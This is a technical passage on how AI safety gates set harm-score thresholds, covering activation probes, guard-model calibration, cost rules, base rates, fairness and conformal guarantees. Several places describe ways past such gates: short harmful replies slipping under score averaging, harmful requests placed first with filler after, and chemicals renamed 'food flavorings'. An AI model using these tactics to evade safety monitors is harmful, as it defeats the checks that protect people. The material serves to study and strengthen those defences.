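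The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does the same job without a second language model. At token t, the program joins the activations from all layers of Claude into one long list of numbers, ψₜ, and calculates

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

harm score = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

Training sets the weights W and the constant b. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. The researchers illustrate this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. They estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

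**Averaging.** A single token can produce a high value by accident, for example when a dangerous-sounding word appears in a harmless sentence. During training, the researchers therefore averaged z over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token has a value of +8 and the other fifteen have −4. The mean is (8 − 60) / 16 = −3.25, which corresponds to a harm score of 0.04. Without averaging, the one token would have a harm score of 0.9997 and would trigger a refusal at almost any threshold. For the mean to be above zero, at least six of the sixteen tokens would need a value of +8, with the rest at −4.

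In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new value into a running average, so it needs to store only one number. A spike fades gradually instead of dropping out after 16 tokens. If the newest token had a weight of 2/17, a common equivalent of a 16-token window, the spike in the example would raise the average from −4 to about −2.6.

Averaging makes very short harmful replies harder to catch. Three tokens at +8 after thirteen at −4 have a mean of −1.75, so the gate would probably let them through. This may matter little for the weapons-related material that Anthropic's probe targets, since useful instructions are usually long. It matters more for a guard against self-harm, where a one-word "yes" can be dangerous. Lenin and colleagues point out that benchmarks can hide the problem because most of the harmful replies in them are long. HaloGuard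 2.0 can stop a reply because of a single token, but only if that token's harm probability is at least 0.975. Otherwise, it stops the reply if two consecutive tokens reach 0.70.

Anthropic's researchers had one label for each exchange between a user and the model, and it didn't show where any harmful content began. The simplest training method would apply that label to every token. Two replies might begin with the same paragraph on the history of fertiliser, after which one explains how to make a bomb and the other discusses crop yields. This method would label the shared paragraph "harmful" in the first reply and "harmless" in the second, so training would push its score towards 0.5.

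A score of 0.5 might be a reasonable forecast of where the reply is heading, but the paragraph itself is harmless. A streaming gate checks the score repeatedly and stops the reply at the first flag, so using scores like this would cut off many good replies in their first lines.

The researchers solved this by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For an exchange with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), it is

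L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. The weights w add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's harm score is highest. τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on those places, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose a harmful reply has a z̄ of −4 at two points in its harmless opening and +3 at one point in the harmful part. With equal weights, the average loss is 2.70, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's scores up. With the new weights, the harmful part gets 99.8% of the weight and the loss is only 0.06, so training would barely change the opening's scores. If the whole reply were harmless, the +3 would be a false alarm, and the same weights would give a loss of about 3, nearly all of it from that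 point.

The probe did best with both changes and worst with neither. Using all layers also helped, and attacks on that version of the probe succeeded about 1.4% of the time in a test on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. The true rate may be higher, because the test counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged the exchange at any point. In deployment, Anthropic uses such a probe to decide which exchanges a larger classifier should check.

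### Do the scores behave like probabilities?

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared twelve existing guard models with their own LLaDA-Guard. Most guards predict a label from the text, whereas LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text is under each label. Its program hides a random 15% of the tokens, has the model fill them in on the assumption that the text is unsafe, and then does the same on the assumption that it is safe. After averaging over three such samples, it computes

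s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and the harm score is σ(s). If the two log-probabilities are −120 and −122, s is 2 and the harm score is 0.88. This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of traffic were unsafe, the same evidence would imply a probability of about 0.07.

Lek and colleagues measured calibration using expected calibration error. They grouped verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of correct verdicts. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.10. This table shows the results for four of the guards.

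| Test set | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B | LLaDA-Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| XSTest (prompts) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| SafeRLHF (replies) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| XSTest (replies) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
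| PHTest (harmless prompts only) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average error of all thirteen models, but it comes first on only one of the seven test sets. The differences between test sets are larger than those between the guards' averages. For example, Qwen3Guard's error is 0.03 on XSTest replies and 0.27 on OpenAI's moderation set. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which the Qwen Team had already found to be a poor match for OpenAI's permissive labels, so part of the 0.27 probably reflects a difference in policy. A developer can't assume that a guard that is well calibrated for one policy and one kind of traffic will be well calibrated for another.

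**Guards can judge the prompt instead of the reply.** Lek and colleagues also took 250 safe replies and attached each one to a safe prompt and to an unsafe prompt, so the correct verdict on the reply was "safe" both times. The share of replies that Qwen3Guard called unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompt than with the safe one, compared with 31 points for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for checking prompts and replies, gave the same verdicts with both prompts.

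Lenin and colleagues found the same fault in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. It correctly handled only 13.9% of test pairs in which one reply to a prompt was safe and the other unsafe. In its training data, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by looking at the prompt alone. The researchers then added training pairs that differed only in whether the reply gave harmful help, and averaged the weights of the old and new models. F1 across six benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 83.6%. But they had used errors on those same benchmarks to decide which examples to create, so the gain on unfamiliar traffic may be smaller.

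Hiding the prompt from the guard is a poor remedy, because a harmful reply can look harmless without it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports attacks in which users told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings". When Anthropic replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that evaluates the reply together with the prompt, testers found serious weaknesses about half as often.

In another test, Lek and colleagues placed the decisive words at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several conventional guards did much worse when the words came early in a long text, while LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best performance. This is probably because conventional guards process text from left to right and classify it at the end, whereas LLaDA-Guard uses the words on both sides of each gap. An attacker could exploit this weakness by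 putting the harmful request first and adding filler after it.

HaloGuard 2.0 scores two windows of a long reply, one at the start and one at the end, because an attacker could hide harmful content at whichever end went unscored. Together the windows cover roughly twice the 2,048 tokens of its training examples, so the middle of a much longer reply is not scored.

Lek and colleagues also revealed the XSTest prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recalculated the score at each step. Conventional guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty when one suspicious fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more smoothly. In variants of a request for credit card details, the conventional guards' classifications depended mostly on the phrase "credit card details", and moving it could reverse them.

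A jump isn't necessarily a mistake, since one word can change what a sentence means. The reversals are stronger evidence of a fault, although the researchers illustrate them with only a few hand-made examples. Jumps also limit what a developer can achieve by adjusting the threshold. If nearly all of a guard's scores are below 0.05 or above 0.95, moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 changes very few decisions and doesn't correct the guard's confident mistakes.

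## Where should the threshold be set?

A threshold determines how often a gate makes each kind of mistake, so choosing a threshold means deciding how bad each kind is. If the score is a calibrated probability and the developer can put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is, simple arithmetic gives the best threshold. Developers often lack the calibrated score, the numbers, or both, and many instead set a limit on one kind of mistake.

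### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a reply is harmful. If the gate releases the reply, the expected cost is p · C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed failure. If the gate refuses, the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false refusal. Refusing is cheaper when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

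The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false refusal. If they are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% probability of harm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, and the gate refuses a reply that is 98% likely to be harmless.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version in which correct decisions also have costs or benefits. His example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys a customer, which he prices at $20, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x). This threshold is 40% for a $10 payment and 3.8%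 for a $1,000 payment, so a 10% chance of fraud justifies refusing only the larger one.

Elkan also warns that all gains and losses must be measured from the same baseline. If a developer counts a useful answer as a gain when the gate releases it and as a loss when the gate withholds it, the developer has counted the same value twice.

The cost rule is closely related to Chow's reject option, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which the system rejects an input when the expected loss from answering is at least c, the loss from rejecting. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and c is 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

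Chow's c applies to every rejection, even when the withheld answer was wrong, whereas the cost rule above assigns no cost to withholding a wrong answer. The two rules give the same threshold if C_miss is defined as the extra cost of releasing a wrong answer instead of withholding it. If an error costs 100 times as much as a rejection, C_miss is 99 times the cost of a rejection, and both formulas give a threshold of 1%.

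*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the same arithmetic in a test's instructions, which tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 9 points at t = 0.9 and 3 at t = 0.75, although the paper prints 2 for the latter. A model won't necessarily follow such an instruction. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to train one model for several confidence targets failed to make it distinguish between them, and claims the first success.

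### Reading a point off each curve

Chow assumed that someone could name the cost of rejecting. Research on selective prediction instead examines what each threshold would achieve. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a system as a pair: a classifier f, which produces answers, and a selection function g, which in the simplest case is 1 when the system gives the answer and 0 when it abstains. Then

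coverage = E[g(x)]

risk = E[loss · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where E is the average over all inputs. Each threshold gives one coverage and one risk, and plotting these pairs produces the risk-coverage curve.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured points on this curve for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The table scales their results to 10,000 photographs.

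| Photographs answered | Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.5% | 646 |
| 9,596 | 4.9% | 466 |
| 8,466 | 1.5% | 126 |
| 7,856 | 0.9% | 72 |

The last row is the point with coverage 0.79 and risk 0.009. Of the first 404 answers withheld, 180 (about 45%) were wrong. Going from the third row to the fourth withholds another 610 answers, of which only 54 (about 9%) were wrong.

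*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. A developer who is just willing to withhold answers with that 9% chance of being wrong is therefore treating an error as about 11 times as bad as a withheld answer.

The usual plot for harm scores is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The horizontal axis shows the share of acceptable outputs that the gate stops, and the vertical axis shows the share of harmful outputs that it stops. The point (0.005, 0.95) represents a threshold at which the gate stops 0.5% of acceptable outputs and 95% of harmful ones. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the gate stops nothing, to the top right, where it stops everything.

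Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on how common harmful outputs are, so the curve alone can't show how many of a gate's refusals would be right.

### When harm is rare

Suppose 100 of one million requests are harmful, and a gate operates at the ROC point just described. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.5% of 999,900), so only 1.9% of its refusals are correct. If a better score let the gate stop the same 95 while flagging only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would wrongly refuse about 500, and 16% of its refusals would be correct.

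This share is the gate's precision. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, relates it to prevalence π and the likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful cases flagged divided by the share of harmless cases flagged:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × likelihood ratio

The first gate's likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.005, or 190. The gate would need a ratio of 9,999, or only about 95 false refusals in the million, for half of its refusals to be right. At a prevalence of 1%, a ratio of 99 would be enough. Pollanen studies the tools that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be re-arrested for violence before trial, and estimates their ratios at roughly 2 to 6. Even a ratio of 6 gives a precision of only 16% when 3% of defendants are re-arrested for violence.

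A gate with low precision can still be worth using. If a false refusal does one unit of harm and a miss does 99, the 100 misses that occur without a gate do 9,900 units of harm. The first gate has 5 misses and 5,000 false refusals, which total 5,495 units. The improved gate's total is 995.

The ranking of the first gate and no gate reverses when they are compared by accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. The first gate is 99.5% accurate, while releasing everything is 99.99% accurate.

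F1 can also hide the difference between the two gates. On a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, they would score 97.2% and 97.4%, even though the first makes ten times as many false refusals. On the real traffic, the gap would be visible, at 3.7% and 27%, but F1 would still treat a miss and a false refusal as equally bad. A third gate that stopped only 50 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones would have an F1 of 59%. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false refusal, however, that gate's weighted errors would total 4,970 units, five times the improved gate's total.

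Prevalence can change which system looks best. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images and calculated what their precision would be if 1% of images were synthetic. A combination of several detectors had looked better than one of the single detectors in the original test, but at 1% prevalence its precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector, because its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

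Scores for abstention can contain similar hidden assumptions about how abstaining compares with answering. Zhang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer on overall accuracy, and no worse than a right answer on hallucination rate.

### Minimising cost or limiting one error

The three common ways to choose a threshold can give different values for the same score. The figures below are invented. They describe a guard model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and then used on the million requests above. A false refusal counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss counts as 99.

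| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 80 | 500 | 13.8% | 2,480 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 1,200 | 7.0% | 2,190 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 5,495 |

A developer who wants to minimise expected loss chooses a threshold of 0.99. One who accepts false refusals on about 0.05% of harmless requests chooses 0.999, and one who will let through at most 5% of harmful requests chooses 0.9.

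Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 stops 5 more harmful requests and 3,800 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is at least 760 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Staying at 0.999 makes sense only if a miss is less than 70 times as bad as a false refusal.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that, for systems that can abstain, three goals lead to the same kind of strategy: minimising the total penalty for errors and abstentions, maximising coverage at a fixed risk, and minimising risk at a fixed coverage. The system releases answers whose expected loss is below a cut-off and withholds those above it, choosing at random at the cut-off if necessary. The goals differ only in where they put the cut-off.

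Limits are popular because it is hard to say how much worse an error is than a withheld output. Franc and colleagues mention cases where the two are measured in different physical units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver, which is hard to put a number on. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers cases where the limit is sometimes set by how quickly someone can process the withheld inputs. If reviewers can read 500 cases a day, a threshold that sends them 5,000 won't work, however bad the errors are.

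**A limit on false refusals** is the easiest kind to apply because harmless examples are plentiful, but it holds only for the traffic used to set the threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of its monitors to flag 1% of WildChat. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations. Raising the thresholds to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M weakened the monitors. For gpt-oss-safeguard, leaks rose from 162 to 270 out of 344 test requests.

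The choice of harmless examples matters even more when they resemble harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes with thresholds set on other data. The main probes blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Other classifiers blocked fewer of these harmless requests but missed many harmful ones.

A gate can also stop the intended share of requests but choose the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues describe models that either solve a problem or pass it on. One trained model chose to solve 82.4% of problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but 21% of its individual choices were wrong.

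**A maximum miss rate** suits a developer whose main concern is harm, but setting one requires harmful examples that resemble future attacks. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the models refused 64.8% of harmful prompts after surface rewording, but only 4.7% of those reframed with persuasion. A threshold that met the limit on reworded prompts could therefore miss far more of the persuasive ones. Conformal methods give such limits a statistical guarantee, provided future cases resemble the calibration set.

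### When the score is not a probability

A developer who took the cost rule's 1% and applied it directly to the guard in the table would make a serious mistake. That guard learned from data in which half the requests were harmful, so its 0.99 means a 99% chance of harm *in such a mixture*. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a new prevalence. In terms of odds, if b is the old prevalence and b′ the new one,

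new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. If the prevalence of harm is 1 in 10,000 instead of one half, those odds must be divided by 9,999, which gives a corrected probability of about 1%. For a 1% threshold on the probability of harm, the right threshold on the raw score is therefore about 0.99. At a raw score of 0.01, the real probability of harm would be about one in a million.

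This correction assumes that only the mixture has changed, and that harmful and harmless requests each look as they did in training. That may not be true of real traffic, so it is safer to count the harmful requests in each score range. In the table, 710 requests score between 0.99 and 0.999, and 10 of them (1.4%) are harmful, which is above the 1% limit. Between 0.9 and 0.99, 5 of 3,805 (0.13%) are harmful. Counting gives the same threshold of 0.99 without assuming that the scores are probabilities.

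Elkan recommends finding a threshold by experiment when a classifier ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are too extreme. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), choosing reject thresholds from the ROC curve, which is built from measured error rates, is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory but has performed better on real datasets, where nobody knows the exact probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's single threshold stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

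Calibration matters mainly near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if a system answers above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But for rare harms, calibration is hardest to check near the threshold. A random sample of 10,000 requests from the example would contain, on average, one harmful request, so a developer needs a much larger sample or one chosen to include more high-scoring requests.

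A developer can use recalibration to decide where to set the threshold, but it can't make a weak score better at detecting failures because, as Pollanen stresses, it doesn't change the ranking of cases.

A classifier's default threshold may not be the best one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, rather than the customary 0.5. But 0.1 isn't necessarily right for deployment, because it depends on the benchmark's share of harmful examples and on F1's equal weighting of false positives and false negatives.

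### Catastrophic harms

The cost rule gives strange results when a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. If a miss is ten million times as bad as a false refusal, the rule sets the threshold at about a one in ten million probability of harm. When 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, the gate would have to refuse every request unless the score gave strong evidence that it was harmless. No realistic set of labelled examples could confirm a probability that small. In the extreme case where no errors are allowed, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that a linear classifier may have to reject every input in the worst case.

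Some of the difficulty comes from confusing the harm of a catastrophe with the expected harm of a miss. Most people who obtain a dangerous answer would fail to use it, and some could have found it elsewhere. If one harmful reply in 100,000 led to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the expected harm of a miss would be 100 times that of a false refusal, not ten million times, and the threshold would be back near 1%. But nobody can measure that rate, and if it were one in 1,000, the threshold would be 0.01%.

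A developer can reduce the damage from a bad guess by applying the strict threshold only where a catastrophe is conceivable, such as detailed questions about growing dangerous viruses. False refusals then affect a small part of the traffic, and harmful requests make up a larger share of what the gate checks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly suggests that systems for detecting impersonation run their checks at high-value decision points, where the higher base rate improves precision. It adds that a callback before a large money transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls, because an unnecessary callback does less harm than a wrongly blocked call.

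### Thresholds that vary with context and identity

No single threshold suits every use. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller has an obvious purpose on a hospital's internal system, where a false refusal could delay treatment. In an app for distressed teenagers, the same question is a warning sign, and failing to flag it could be fatal.

For factual questions, users can reasonably choose their own threshold, since they usually bear the consequences of a wrong answer. A student exploring ideas might accept 60% confidence, while a pharmacist might want 99%. Letting users choose doesn't work for dangerous requests, because the person harmed is often someone else, and an attacker would choose the most permissive setting.

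Verified identity could affect both the estimated probability that a request is harmful and the threshold for refusing it. Suppose a certain kind of request is 500 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 requests from the general public is harmful, such a request has a 4.8% chance of being harmful. If the figure for verified virologists is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.5%. A gate with a 1% threshold would therefore refuse the request from a member of the public and allow it from a virologist. Raising the threshold for virologists because fewer of their requests are harmful would count the same evidence twice, so a higher threshold needs a separate reason, such as the greater harm from interrupting their work. The lower prevalence may also not last, since extra access gives attackers a reason to steal verified accounts.

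One objection is that this treats people unequally when they ask the same thing. Verification favours those with recognised employers, while a self-taught researcher or a student at a little-known university may be equally harmless but unable to prove it. The same arithmetic would also justify setting thresholds by nationality or language if these predicted misuse, and most people would think that unfair even if the prediction were accurate.

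Using the same score and threshold for everyone doesn't remove all the unfairness. Suppose a gate stops 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones in both groups. Of the requests it refuses, 1.9% of the general public's are harmful but only 0.19% of the virologists' are, because the virologists make a smaller share of harmful requests to begin with. Pollanen cites a proof by Chouldechova that a classifier cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across groups when their base rates differ.

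Using account history as evidence raises another problem. Pollanen models a group with more recorded "risk factors" because the police watch its members more closely, even though they offend at the same rate as others. Under his simplified assumptions, the best achievable precision is lower for that group, by a factor of six in one illustration. A gate that used past flags as evidence could have a similar effect on a toxicologist whose harmless questions often trigger it, since each false flag would make the next more likely.

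One objection to verification itself is that it reduces privacy by linking questions to a name. People who ask about abortion, drug use or an abusive partner may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A provider can limit this problem by requiring identification only for a few dangerous subjects, but it would still hold a list of who asked about them, which could be a target for theft or a legal demand.

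## What can a statistical guarantee promise about a threshold?

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can use past traffic to set a threshold that limits a gate's error rate on future traffic. It does not require the model to be accurate or its scores to be probabilities, but it does assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. It limits only the rate that the developer calibrated for, so a guarantee about refusals, for example, does not cover harm.

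### Why a quantile limits refusals

The basic result is Dobriban's quantile rule for limiting refusals. Suppose a developer has 999 past requests and wants to refuse at most 1% of future ones. The developer generates a reply to each request, computes the 999 losses, and sets the threshold at the 990th smallest. The proof that this works has four steps.

1. The next request also produces a loss, which makes 1,000 losses in all. Assume that they are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same traffic meet this condition if the model and its settings stay the same.
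2. Sort the 1,000 losses from smallest to largest, and assume for now that no two are equal. Because every ordering was equally likely, the new loss has the same chance of being in each of the 1,000 positions.
3. The new loss exceeds the 990th smallest calibration loss exactly when it is in one of the positions from 991 to 1,000.
4. These are 10 of 1,000 equally likely positions, so the gate refuses the new request with probability 1%.

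Ties can only lower this figure. The gate refuses only if the new loss is strictly larger than at least 990 of the others, and at most 10 of the 1,000 losses can be that large. If every reply had the same loss, the gate would never refuse.

For n calibration cases and a target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest loss, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

If k is larger than n, no such loss exists and the gate has to release everything. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 calibration cases.

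The 1% refusal rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 999 independent cases and no ties, the gate's actual refusal rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 1% for nearly half of them. A developer who wants at least 95% confidence that the gate's rate stays below 1% can use the 995th smallest loss as the threshold instead.

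The proof holds whatever the loss measures. If each reply's loss were a random number, the gate would still refuse 1% of requests, and 99% of harmful replies would get through. Even with a perfect score, if 3% of replies are harmful, a gate that refuses only 1% of replies must release at least two thirds of the harmful ones.

### Limiting one kind of error

To limit false refusals, a developer can apply the same proof to harmless cases alone. Given 999 replies that reviewers have judged harmless, the developer sets the threshold at the 990th smallest harm score. A new harmless reply then has at most a 1% chance of scoring above it, however common harmful replies are. The calculation does not limit how often harmful replies are missed because they score below the threshold.

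To limit misses, the developer calibrates on harmful cases alone. With 99 harmful replies and a 5% target, the gate refuses any reply whose harm score is at or above the fifth smallest of the 99. A new harmful reply gets through only if its score is among the lowest five when it is ranked with those 99, and the probability of that is at most 5%. A useful threshold at this target needs at least 19 harmful examples, and a target of 0.1% needs 999. Collecting that many realistic examples of a rare and dangerous kind of request may be impossible.

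A single gate can meet limits on both false refusals and misses only if the score separates failures from acceptable outputs well enough. If the limit on false refusals requires a threshold of at least 0.7 and the limit on misses requires one of at most 0.4, no threshold meets both limits. The developer then needs a better score or has to relax one of the limits.

A limit on the miss rate across all harmful replies can also allow a much higher miss rate in one group. If a tenth of harmful replies are in a language the guard model handles badly, the gate could miss half of those and still miss only 5% overall. Developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration, but each group then needs enough examples of its own.

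### Conformal risk control

For factual answers, a developer usually wants to limit how often a wrong answer reaches a user. That depends on both the correctness of the answer and the gate's decision. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, extends the argument to losses of this kind. The loss must have a known maximum and must never fall as the gate becomes more permissive. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the developer chooses the most permissive threshold for which

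(1 + total loss on the calibration set) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the largest loss that the new case could cause.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, apply this method to maths problems. A model writes one solution to each problem within a fixed number of tokens. The score is the average of the largest tenth of the −log p values for the tokens in the answer text, which follows the model's reasoning. A high score means the model assigned low probability to several tokens in the answer. The gate releases a finished answer if its score is below the threshold. The loss is 1 if the released answer is wrong and 0 otherwise.

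Their example uses 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%. One plus the number of wrong calibration answers released can be at most 301 × 0.065, or about 19.6, so the gate may release at most 18 wrong answers. The threshold is the 19th lowest score among the wrong answers, and the gate releases only answers that score below it.

The guarantee comes from pooling the new problem with the 300 others and treating each of the 301 in turn as the new one, with the threshold computed from the remaining 300. Each of the 19 lowest-scoring wrong answers would pass, because leaving it out raises the threshold to the score of the 20th. The 20th and any above it would not pass, because the threshold would stay at the score of the 19th. At most 19 of the 301 cases can therefore be wrong and still pass. The real new problem is equally likely to be any of the 301, so the probability that the gate releases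 a wrong answer to it is at most 19/301, or about 6.3%.

With Qwen3-8B and a limit of roughly 4,000 tokens, the gate reduced wrong answers on the competition problems of Omni-MATH from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8%. It also withheld many correct answers, which fell from 29.3% to 16.7%. On another set of maths problems, DAPO, the gate released wrong answers to 7.1% of problems, above the target. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the average, and a single test can come out higher. When Chen and Li divided the DAPO problems into calibration and test sets in 2,000 different ways, the average was 6.4%.

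The method lets a gate release all finished answers if errors are already rare. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, made so few mistakes on the DAPO calibration problems that the rule released every finished answer.

*Conformal abstention* uses such methods to decide when a model should withhold an answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, who proposed the iterative prompting score, applied conformal abstention to hallucinations in another 2024 paper. Similar calibration can determine how many doubtful claims a program deletes from an answer.

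### Wrong among all requests, or wrong among released answers

The 6.5% limit applies to released errors as a share of *all* problems, including those for which the user got no answer. Someone reading an answer needs to know what share of the *released* answers are wrong. That share is the risk on the risk-coverage curve, and it equals the rate of released errors over all problems divided by coverage. If a gate releases half of all answers and 5% of all problems end in a released error, 10% of the released answers are wrong. The table shows this calculation for Qwen3-8B with the gate in place.

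| Problems and token limit | Correct and released | Wrong and released | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4K | 33.9% | 7.1% | 17% |
| DAPO, 8K | 39.1% | 5.9% | 13% |
| Omni-MATH, 4K | 16.7% | 5.8% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH, 8K | 18.0% | 6.5% | 27% |

On Omni-MATH, the gate met its 6.5% target even though more than a quarter of the answers it released were wrong. A gate that released only 3% of answers would meet the target even if all of them were wrong.

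**The BOKBO guarantee.** These two rates are easy to confuse, even in a formal proof. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model proposes several movements, a program selects one, and the gate decides whether the robot makes it or does nothing. A small neural network produces the harm score by predicting whether the movement will be unsafe, which nearly always means too forceful.

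According to their main theorem, at most a chosen share ε of the movements the robot makes are unsafe. However, the formula for the threshold counts calibration decisions that were both executed and unsafe, and divides by the number of *all* calibration decisions, including those where the gate stopped the robot. The proof applies the standard argument for conformal risk control, which limits this same fraction, and has no step that extends the limit to the share of executed movements. It therefore supports only a limit on unsafe movements as a share of all decisions. With a 5% target and 78% of decisions executed, up to 6.4% of the executed movements could be unsafe.

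In the simulations, the median unsafe rate among executed movements was 2.7%, well below either figure. The rate met the 5% target in 86% of random splits of the data. In a larger test, a threshold tuned on held-out data without the conformal correction had nearly the same typical unsafe rate as the conformal threshold, 3.4% compared with 3.1%. But it was less dependable, with rates as high as 14.3% across repeated splits, compared with 6.1% for the conformal threshold.

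Singh and colleagues also tested a separate threshold for each of ten tasks. A single shared threshold met the 5% target in only 71% of splits for the task of moving a ketchup bottle. Separate thresholds met it in at least 93% of splits for every task, but the share of movements executed fell from 80% to 74%.

A guarantee about the error rate among released answers needs a different method, because the number of released answers changes with the threshold, and a stricter threshold can raise their error rate if some of the most confident answers are wrong. One solution, Learn-then-Test, checks each candidate threshold separately.

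Suppose a developer fixes ten candidate thresholds in advance and wants 90% confidence that at most 10% of released answers are wrong. For each threshold, the developer counts the N calibration answers that the gate would release and the W of those that are wrong, then calculates the probability of seeing W or fewer errors if the true error rate were 10%. The threshold passes if this probability is at most 1%, which is the permitted 10% chance of wrongly passing a threshold divided evenly among the ten. If none of the released answers is wrong, the probability is 0.9 to the power N, so a threshold with no errors still needs at least 44 released answers to pass.

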